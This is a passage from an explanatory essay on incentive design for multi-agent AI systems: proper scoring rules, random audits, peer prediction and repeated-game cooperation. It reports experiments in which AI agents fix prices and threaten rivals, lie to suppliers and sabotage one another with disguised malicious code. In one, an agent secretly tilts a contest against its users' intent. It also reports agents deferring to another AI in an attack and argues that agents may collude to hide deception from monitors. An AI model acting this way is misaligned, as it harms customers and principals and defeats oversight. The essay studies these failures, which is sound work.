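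*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a deeper objection to payments based on pivot charges. They assume that each agent has one fixed set of preferences, but a language model's preferences can shift with its prompt. The paper argues that for any such payments, some combination of prompts makes an agent better off misreporting its preferences. This is less of a problem for reports of confidence, because an audit checks them against what happened, not against the agent's preferences. It is still a problem when an agent benefits from being selected, because the orchestrator can't cancel a benefit that changes with the prompt.

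### The risk in rare audits

Auditing less often leaves the average payment unchanged but makes each payment much less predictable. Suppose the orchestrator audits each fix with 10% probability. If A reports honestly, it loses 0.5 in nine rounds out of ten on average, because it pays its charge and receives nothing when there is no audit. In an audited round, it gains 19.1 if its fix works and 3.1 if it doesn't. Its average gain is 1.14 per round, the same as if the orchestrator audited every fix.

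At that audit rate, Zhou and colleagues found that payments for the web searches varied 15 times as much as under full auditing, and payments for the database failures varied 30 times as much. In more than half of the rounds, nobody faced an audit. An agent trained on such payments would need many more examples, and a small operator in an open market might run out of money before its first large payment.

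An agent that dislikes risk may also report dishonestly under such a score. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100 times the Brier score. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5. Liu and Saona derive payments that make such an agent honest, but the designer must know how strongly the agent dislikes risk. Rules that work however much the agent dislikes risk reveal little more than which outcome it considers more likely.

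Standard training methods maximise average reward, so attitudes to risk may matter more for the companies that run agents than for the models. Even so, an orchestrator that needs honest confidence reports from agents whose attitude to risk is unknown should audit more often than the minimum that would work for agents maximising average reward. With six agents and a 30% audit rate, it would check 1.8 pieces of work per round on average, which would cost $0.90 at $0.50 per check. Checking all six would cost $3 and make confidence reports unnecessary, so random audits make sense mainly where a reliable check is possible but expensive.

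## Rewarding honest reports when there is no answer key

The payments in the last section depend on someone eventually finding out whether a patch worked, but some reports will never be checked in this way. A reviewing agent may be judging how easy the code will be to maintain, or looking for a fault that would take years to show up. Peer prediction, a family of methods for such cases, pays each agent according to how its report relates to other agents' reports.

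### Predicting another agent's report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for people who review products and papers. One reviewer submits a report, and the system uses it to forecast what a second reviewer will report. The system then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, like those in the last section, and pays the first reviewer according to the score.

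Suppose two reviewing agents look for a bug that is present half the time. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the first agent sees a bug, the second will report a bug with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first sees none, that probability is 0.32. The payment is again the Brier score, 1 − (outcome − prediction)², but the outcome is now the other agent's report, which counts as 1 for a bug and 0 for none.

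When a reviewer sees a bug and reports it, the forecast that the other reviewer will also report a bug is 0.68. The first reviewer earns 0.90 if the other does and 0.54 if not, an average of 0.78. If it hides the bug, the forecast is 0.32 and it earns 0.65 on average. Each reviewer therefore does best by reporting honestly as long as the other does, which makes honesty an equilibrium.

Rewarding the reviewers for agreeing would also work here, but it fails when bugs are rare. If only 10% of patches have a bug, a reviewer that sees one should expect the other to report nothing 62% of the time, so an agent rewarded for agreement would keep quiet. Under peer prediction, reporting the bug raises the system's forecast that the other reviewer will report one from 0.22 to only 0.38. Because 0.38 matches the reviewer's own expectation, the expected reward is 0.76 for reporting the bug and 0.73 for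 staying silent.

The payments also have to cover the effort of reviewing. In the original example, a reviewer that guesses without reading the patch earns 0.72 points, only 0.065 less than one that reads it. Miller and colleagues prove that multiplying all the payments by a constant preserves honesty while making effort worthwhile. If reading a patch costs $0.50, the system must pay about $7.70 per point.

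To make the forecast, the system needs estimates of how common bugs are and how often reviewers miss them. Miller and colleagues suggest getting these from past reviews. What one reviewer sees must also help predict what the other will report. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) describes an AI reviewer that rejected a plan for rewarding honest grading because the plan scored each grader against a number unrelated to what the grader had seen.

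A reviewer that can predict the other reviewer's report better than the system can has a reason to lie. Suppose it knows that the other reviewer runs on a model that always overlooks this kind of bug. Reporting the bug would earn 0.54, and hiding it would earn 0.90. Miller and colleagues compare this to an employee who tells the boss what the boss already thinks. They propose asking separately for any other information that helps predict the other report. The shop could ask both whether there is a bug and whether a reviewer running on that model would find it.

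### When everyone gives the same answer

If both reviewers always say "bug", the forecast of 0.68 is always followed by a report of a bug, and each earns 0.90 without reading anything. Neither can gain by doing something else, so this is also an equilibrium, and both earn more than they would by telling the truth. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that such an equilibrium is unavoidable when there are two agents, one task and two possible reports, and the agents are asked only what they saw.

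With three or more reviewers, the system can fund each payment by charging another reviewer, so that the group as a whole can't gain by colluding. But this doesn't make honesty more attractive, because if the reviewers are alike, each receives zero on average whether they report honestly or settle on an empty agreement, and the empty agreement saves them the work of reading. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites several experiments in which people reported honestly and one in which they settled on an empty agreement.

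Training can also lead a language model to give the same answer to almost any question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts gave. After long training, the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer each time. The reward was for agreement alone, with no forecast to correct for common answers.

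Rewards of this kind sometimes work. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that a small Llama model that had failed to learn from weak rewards succeeded after extra training on mathematics and on worked reasoning. To look for an explanation, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in the votes have a shared component across whole batches of training examples. This matters because errors that all push the model the same way can't cancel out as scattered errors can.

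### Scoring across many tasks

An agent that always says "bug" agrees with its partner just as often on different patches as on the same one. A method by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which Shnayder and colleagues extend, uses this fact to remove the reward for such uninformative agreement. It adds 1 point when two reviewers agree about the same patch, and deducts 1 point when one reviewer's report on a patch matches the other's report on a different patch. The reviewers don't know in advance which patches will be used for which comparison.

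| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same patch | Agreement across patches | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they see | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "bug" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they see | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The system no longer needs to know how common bugs are. Reviewers who reverse every report earn as much as honest ones, but they have to do as much work, and a few patches with known bugs would expose them. The reward also shrinks when bugs are rare, which is a bigger practical problem. If 10% of patches have a bug, honest reviewers earn only 0.065 on average, so the system must pay almost three times as much per point to cover the same cost of reading.

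Rewarding exact agreement can be a mistake when there are more than two possible reports. If two reviewers rate a bug's severity from 1 to 5, a 4 from one makes both a 4 and a 5 from the other more likely. Shnayder and colleagues found the same pattern in grades on a large online course platform. Their Correlated Agreement mechanism counts two reports as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Under this rule, no combination of strategies earns a higher reward than honesty, and reporting without looking at the work always earns less.

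Other methods reward agents based on the mutual information between their reports, which measures how much one agent's reports reveal about another's. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) credits this idea to Kong and Schoenebeck. The approach works because distorting a report can destroy information about the other agent's reports but can't add any.

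The version in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) uses the determinant of the table of joint reports. The two honest reviewers both say "bug" 34% of the time, both say "no bug" 34% of the time, and disagree in each direction 16% of the time, so the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. It is zero if both always say "bug", and 0.045 if one reviewer reverses a quarter of its reports at random. A reviewer's strategy multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1, so no strategy gives it a larger absolute value than honesty does, whatever the other reviewer does. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies this score to language-model agents.

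A system can also ask each agent for a forecast instead of computing one. In Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how often others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses this score as a training reward to stop models from telling users what they want to hear. The advantage of honesty shrinks if respondents already know how common each answer is, or if they give the same answer for different reasons. The paper treats the second condition as a concern for language models because they can reach the same answer by different chains of reasoning.

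### Bonuses and cutoffs

Under most of these methods, an agent maximizes its average score by reporting honestly, but its operator may care about something other than the average. For example, a developer might keep only the reviewers whose scores pass a cutoff. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show how such a cutoff can reward lying.

One of their examples, the Peer Truth Serum, pays reviewers more for agreeing on a rare report. When two reviewers agree, each receives 1 divided by the frequency of that report. Suppose 10% of patches have a bug and reviewers are right 80% of the time, so they report a bug in 26% of cases. Agreeing on "bug" then pays 3.85, and agreeing on "no bug" pays 1.35. If the other reviewer is honest, honesty earns 1.17 on average, while always saying "bug" earns 1.00. But an honest reviewer gets the top payment on only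 10% of patches, compared with 26% for one that always says "bug". A large enough bonus for top payments would therefore make always saying "bug" more profitable than honesty.

Zhang and colleagues therefore require that, for every possible score cutoff, honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. Honesty is then the best choice for any agent that prefers higher scores, as long as its peer is honest. They found that no existing method met this standard without strong assumptions about how agents' observations are related.

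A lottery can fix this. The system turns the score into a probability of winning a fixed prize. Because there are only two outcomes, a higher average score always means a better chance of winning. In the example, honesty wins 30% of the time and always saying "bug" wins 26%. The lottery also adds noise, which makes it harder to distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing the tasks into groups, running a lottery for each and averaging the results.

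They also propose a method for yes-or-no reports called enforced agreement, which sets in advance how many of each report will count. Suppose the system allows 50 reports of "no bug" in 100 and a reviewer submits 80. The system changes 30 randomly chosen "no bug" reports to "bug" and then pays for plain agreement. A reviewer gains nothing by overusing the common answer, because the system reverses the excess. In most of their tests with two possible reports, this method distinguished careful from careless work better than the other methods that met their standard. It does not meet that standard when there are more than two possible reports.

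### Shades of doubt

A reviewer usually has some degree of suspicion that there is a bug and must decide how much is enough to report one. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that payments can shift this threshold even if every agent starts by following the instructions.

In their main example, each agent's evidence is the sum of a shared part and private noise, both drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The designer tells agents to report "high" above 0.1 and "low" otherwise, and pays them for agreement. An agent with evidence of 0.11 should report "high", but it expects its peer to be above the threshold only about 48% of the time, so "low" pays better. Once agents near the threshold switch, the threshold rises, and agents slightly above the new one have the same reason to switch. Eventually everyone reports "low" whatever they see.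 A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error starts the same drift.

Scoring across tasks keeps agents from settling into uninformative agreement, but it often leaves only one stable threshold, which the designer doesn't choose. In the bell-curve example, that threshold is zero, so agents report "high" half the time. If reviewers were told to flag only the worst tenth of patches but kept adjusting to their payments, they would end up flagging half of all patches.

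Frongillo and colleagues propose collecting finer reports than the decision needs. The shop could ask for low, medium or high suspicion, score these reports with Correlated Agreement, and decide for itself which levels count as "bug". This gives the designer more stable thresholds to choose from.

### A weak model scoring a stronger one

If agents write long answers instead of choosing from a list, the system needs some way to forecast text. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model for this, which they call the expert. To score an answer by a model called the source, they follow these steps:

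1. They show the expert a few past questions with the answers of another model, the target. They then measure the probability the expert gives to the target's actual answer to the new question.
2. They measure this probability again after also showing the expert the source's answers, including its answer to the new question.
3. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

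If the source's answer multiplies the probability by 1.5, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Each model takes a turn as source and as target, and the scores are averaged. If every model always gives the same answer and the expert has learned to expect it, seeing the source's answer doesn't change the probability, so the score is zero.

When all the models and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any agent more. They then prove a weaker result for agents with different prior beliefs, provided that these beliefs come from a common distribution and don't differ without limit. Let *I* bound how strongly any agent thinks one answer predicts another, and let *L* bound how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ, both on a logarithmic scale. With *K* possible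 answers, the number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

(16(*I* + *L*)/ε) × log((*I* + *L*)/ε + *K*/δ).

Then, with probability 1 − δ, no agent can expect to gain more than ε by lying while the others are honest. The idea is that a lie designed to exploit one expert's peculiar beliefs doesn't work on a large and varied group. But if *I* and *L* are both 1, which allows differences of a factor of about 2.7, and ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and *K* is 4, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The main experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so the case for using the method in practice rests on their results rather than on this guarantee.

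In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy on questions from 85 fields and worked better than asking either SmolLM or a model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly.

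Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could identify which of two copies of a model had been told to deceive. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on the witness more than a juror who can work out the answer alone, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage. This makes the two witnesses easier to tell apart.

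The benefit of a weak expert is less consistent than this explanation suggests. With two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B as participants, the honest copy scored higher on 78.5% of questions when the expert had 0.36 billion parameters and on 80.3% when it had 0.5 billion. The share fell to 44.3%, worse than chance, with a 3-billion-parameter expert, but was 74.1% with a 7-billion-parameter expert.

An honest answer can still be wrong. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

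| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Even good scores tend to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome, but a negative correlation means the score favours wrong answers, as peer prediction tended to do with the two largest experts. A developer with a capable judge would have done better to use the judge directly. When Qiu and colleagues averaged results by field, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some answer key.

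### When the reviewers are copies of one model

Peer prediction assumes that agents agree mainly because they are observing the same thing. Copies of one model can also agree because they share habits. *More than Independent* (2026) cites a finding that two copies of a model give the same answer far more often than two people do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models coordinate without communicating by settling on options that stand out, called focal points. Copies may therefore agree on an answer that doesn't reflect what they observed, without exchanging a message.

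As in a vote, honest copies that always make the same mistakes provide no more evidence than one copy, yet they score higher than independent reviewers. In the original example, their reports on the same patch always match, and their reports on different patches match half the time. The multi-task method therefore gives them an average score of 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the independent pair. A developer who kept the highest-scoring reviewers would be selecting for shared errors.

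Qiu and colleagues tested whether their scores merely measured similarity to the majority. The method still worked with participants from different model families. With copies of the same model, results depended on how many lied, and the theorems don't cover collusion. When the group was four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and the expert had 7 billion parameters, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest copies kept their advantage when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were.

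Agents can also coordinate on something real but irrelevant. If both reviewers skip the reading and flag every patch longer than the median, their reports on the same patch always match and their reports on different patches match half the time, so they too earn 0.50. Gao and colleagues prove that no method can rule this out if it relies only on the agents' reports and has no prior knowledge of how their observations are related. Such a method cannot distinguish the intended information from other information the agents share.

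Their remedy is to compare some reports with a trusted check. Suppose the shop uses the multi-task payment for most patches but has an engineer check a random share, paying the reviewer 1 for being right on those. If reading a patch costs the reviewer 0.03 in the same units, the engineer must check about 56% of patches before honest reading leaves the reviewer better off than flagging by length. If the shop instead drops peer prediction and pays a constant amount for every unchecked patch, reading is worthwhile when the engineer checks more than 10%, whatever the other reviewer does. Gao and colleagues prove that the simpler scheme needs fewer checks under a condition met by every applicable peer-prediction method they knew of. A shop that can make even occasional reliable checks should therefore base its payments on those. Peer prediction is more useful where no trusted check exists, and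 the reviewers should then run on models unlikely to share the same mistakes.

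## How goals, training and repeated dealings lead agents to cooperate, collude or fight

The payment rules in the last two sections need a designer to run them. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can also discourage each other from cheating, because an agent that cheats may lose its partner's help later. Economists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

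### When future work keeps an agent honest

Suppose two coding agents help each other with every release. Each can do its share carefully or cheat by sending back careless work and describing it as careful. If both are careful, each gains *R* = 3. If both cheat, each gains *P* = 1. An agent that cheats a careful partner gains *T* = 5, and the partner gets nothing. In a single exchange, cheating gains an agent more whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents would both cheat and get 1 each.

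Repetition can change this. Suppose each agent works carefully until the other cheats, and never again after that. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. (The letter had another meaning in the last section.) It combines the chance that there will be a next round with how much the agent cares about it. Staying honest is then worth

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

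Cheating now brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, which means

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.8, honesty is worth 15 and cheating 9. At δ = 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and cheating 5.4.

A known final round undermines cooperation between agents that deal with each other repeatedly. Neither agent has anything to lose by cheating in the last round, so each should expect the other to cheat then. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

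Permanent punishment is also fragile, because honest work sometimes fails. If each agent's work goes wrong by accident 5% of the time and its partner can't tell accidents from cheating, cooperation ends after about ten rounds on average. The agents could punish for two rounds and then forgive, but δ would have to be at least 0.62 for honesty to be worthwhile. If they forgave after one round, honesty would only match cheating, and only at δ = 1.

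### Identity, memory and visible conduct

For the threat to work, the victim must notice the cheating, remember it, and recognise the cheat when they next meet. AI agents often fail at all three. Anthropic notes that an operator can copy an agent or give it another job at will, and an agent that returns under a new name avoids the later rounds in which it would earn only *P*. If an orchestrator starts each conversation with no record of the last, a coding agent can cheat it without risking future cooperation, however good the coding agent's own memory is.

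The effect of visibility is easy to calculate. If the partner notices cheating with probability *q*, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/[(*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)].

The last column of the table gives the average number of rounds the partnership must last if the agents care as much about later rounds as about this one.

| Chance that the partner notices | Lowest δ that sustains honesty | Average rounds needed |
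|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 11 |

The theory also assumes that each agent chooses independently, but copies of one model tend to choose alike. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced everyone's reward. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with up to 30 requests a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

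### The same condition sustains a cartel

The condition for sustained cooperation is the same whether or not the cooperation benefits anyone else. Suppose the shop has two coding agents review each other's patches, and each agent earns points when its own patch passes and when it finds a fault in the other's. If neither reports the other's bugs, each gets 3 points. If only one reports bugs, it gets 5, and if both do, each gets 1. The threat of losing future cooperation now keeps the agents colluding, and the threshold is again 0.5.

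The shop can weaken this threat by choosing each reviewer at random from ten agents. An agent that breaks the deal then meets the same partner in only a tenth of later rounds, so the threshold rises to 0.91, as it does when the partner notices cheating 10% of the time. The shop should also hide who wrote each patch, or the agents could warn one another about a reviewer who reports bugs. The orchestrator can still keep a full record of all work. But rotation would help much less if the ten agents were copies that all approved buggy patches even without a threat.

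Price-fixing follows the same pattern. Suppose *n* sellers with the same costs agree on a high price and split a profit of *M* equally each round. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly all of *M* for one round, after which the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. Putting *T* = *M*, *R* = *M*/*n* and *P* = 0 into the formula gives a threshold for δ of 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that laboratory experiments with people confirm that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) includes the patience condition in a model of AI sellers in which the agents can differ, as they would in a real market.

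Sellers can reach such an outcome without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes simulations in which separate learning programs, given only their own past profits, came to charge more than the competitive price. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that how stable such prices are depends on timing and on how well sellers can observe one another. There is also evidence from German towns with two competing petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Institutional AI* also cites work on another kind of collusion, in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

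### Language models as sellers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

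The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion, but the matched prices are weaker evidence because identical sellers in full competition would also charge the same price, just above cost. Anthropic classes the matching as collusion but does not give the prices, so we can't tell how much customers overpaid. The agents were also more alike than sellers in a real market would be, and Anthropic suggests that similar behaviour can make competition disappear. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) cites earlier work in which language-model sellers reached collusive prices by themselves, and notes that cooperation in such games varies greatly with the model and the prompt's wording. Unlike older pricing programs, these agents write out reasoning that a regulator could in principle read, but the paper argues that monitoring this reasoning can't detect their collusion.

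In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, different models compete, each running a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents in a recent game could email one another under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices after learning that they would compete on the same street. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the agents were buying drinks at $1.50, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the other two agents agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

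If every customer buys the cheapest drink, keeping the deal earns each of the three sellers a third of 65 cents per customer, or about 22 cents, while undercutting earns 64 cents. By the formula, the deal is worth keeping only if δ is at least 0.66, assuming that the others respond to undercutting by selling at cost. In a game that lasts a year, a patient seller's δ would normally stay above that level until near the end, so the price cut looks short-sighted unless Sol had reason to expect its rivals to respond slowly or not at all.

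Some agents use threats to keep others in a pricing deal. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 joined such a deal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and frequently warned other agents that leaving the agreed price would start a price war. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so because it feared a penalty in the simulation, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. A model that refuses only because it might be caught is a poor partner where its conduct is hard to observe.

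### Three agents with incompatible orders

Agents can also end up fighting without intending to harm one another. This happened in the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, in which three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite one program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

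Each of the three agents saw its work keep disappearing. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. The conflict started only because the agents had different instructions, but each act of retaliation gave its target real evidence of hostility.

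Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up and refused to escalate.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** they were still fighting when the time ran out.

Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic attributes their escalation to the models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

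The truces usually began when an agent realised that the others were following conflicting orders. Agents then left explanations in files or in the notes attached to code changes, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a program it had hidden from the others.

In some episodes, a Mythos agent locked out its rivals before restoring their access and making peace, so the final outcome doesn't always show that the agents fought. Anthropic therefore doubts that general capability makes a model better at handling these conflicts, because a more capable agent can also use force faster. Speed may matter because it can remove the incentive for a truce. If the fighting never ends, no version of the program stays in place and every agent fails, whereas a fair contest gives each a one-in-three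 chance of success. This makes a truce attractive even to an agent that is only trying to carry out its own orders, unless it can lock out both rivals in the first few minutes and avoid later rounds.

A truce isn't always what the agents' principals would want either, because the agents may settle a question that was the principals' to decide. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three versions of the program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. It won under the rules it had tilted, and the losers gave up the task their users had set.

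Sharing a goal removes this kind of conflict, but agents still have to learn to work together. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted, often because the changes conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent stayed within its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. Prompts that assigned roles or put one agent in charge made little difference.

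### What each kind of training might teach

An agent's readiness to defer, compete or deceive may also come from its training. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares three kinds of multi-agent training. Anderson mostly makes predictions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

In fully cooperative training, developers reward agents for working well under an orchestrator. Anderson worries that agents will learn to drop their own task for whatever the group is doing. OpenAI believes that such training helped cause its agents to defer to one another in July 2026, when they jointly attacked another company. This is OpenAI's own explanation of a single case, and the agents who joined in had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. Anthropic's agents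 have also coordinated without permission, but Anderson can only presume that they had similar training. He would be less worried if this training explained most of the behaviour than if the agents had learned to collude as a general way of getting rewards. He also expects limits on message length to push agents towards shorthand that people find hard to read.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that outside testers who looked through the model's automated safety tests found only one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour that could compromise safety measures. In that case, the model was following another AI system's instructions, not acting on its own initiative. This is only a small piece of evidence about deference, and the system card doesn't link the behaviour to any particular training.

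Developers might instead reward each agent for its share of a team's success. Suppose two agents earn one point if their project succeeds, divided according to how much each contributed. If they share their notes, the project succeeds 90% of the time and each gets half the credit, for an expected 0.45 points. If one agent hides its notes, the chance of success falls to 80%, but that agent's share rises to 60%, for an expected 0.48 points. A reward for the team's result alone would have favoured sharing. Anderson predicts that agents would learn to claim credit falsely, let others do the work, and make their own contributions hard to copy. He gives no measured case, and concedes that such training might still improve performance. His prediction is plausible, though, because contributions are hard to measure accurately. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, found that hostile agents received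 too much credit.

The best evidence concerns competitive training and comes from Andon Labs' vending simulations. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resistance to hostile agents had contributed to its dishonesty, and removed that training for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found no deception or attempts to gain power by Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviours disappeared is therefore wrong about price-fixing.

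The change came with lower profits. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 had negotiated. Some of the lost profit had another cause, since Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort. The company guesses that long reasoning filled the model's working memory and forced it to condense its notes more often. The two models may also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of one kind of training. The results still fit what Anthropic says it found when it investigated the effects of its training.

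The improvement did not last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks later, Claude Fable 5 again lied to a supplier about a rival's quote, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. In five Arena games with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. However, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm.

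The prompt may explain some of this behaviour. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, quotes an Arena prompt that tells agents they are competing and threatens to shut down those that earn too little. Many agents also recognised they were in a simulation, and some used this to excuse what they did. The games are therefore better evidence of what models will do under pressure than of how often they would do it in a real business.

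Another model could monitor training and penalise deception. Anderson argues that this won't be enough as long as deception still earns a high reward, because agents would have reason to deceive more subtly or collude to hide it from the monitor. He bases this on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment.

Later models show that refusing to collude doesn't guarantee honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. In one email, it understated the prices it had paid its last distributor by about a fifth. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either, but both lied to suppliers. Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it won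 three of the four games among the three models.

Models did not need to lie to succeed. When models ran a machine alone for a year, GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs never caught in a lie, had the highest average balance at $15,515, compared with $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

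## Whose instructions an agent should act on

An agent that never lies or colludes can still do harm by carrying out an order it should have refused. When the shop's reviewing agent orders another agent to delete the old tax routine, the reviewer's good record isn't enough reason to obey. The record may be a reason to believe that nothing uses the routine any more, but it isn't evidence that the developer has agreed to the deletion.

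An orchestrator has the right to assign work but can still be wrong. If it tells the coding agent to charge tax on the price before the discount, the coding agent should accept that writing the tax calculation is its job. The instruction also implies that tax law requires this, and that claim, like any other, could be false.

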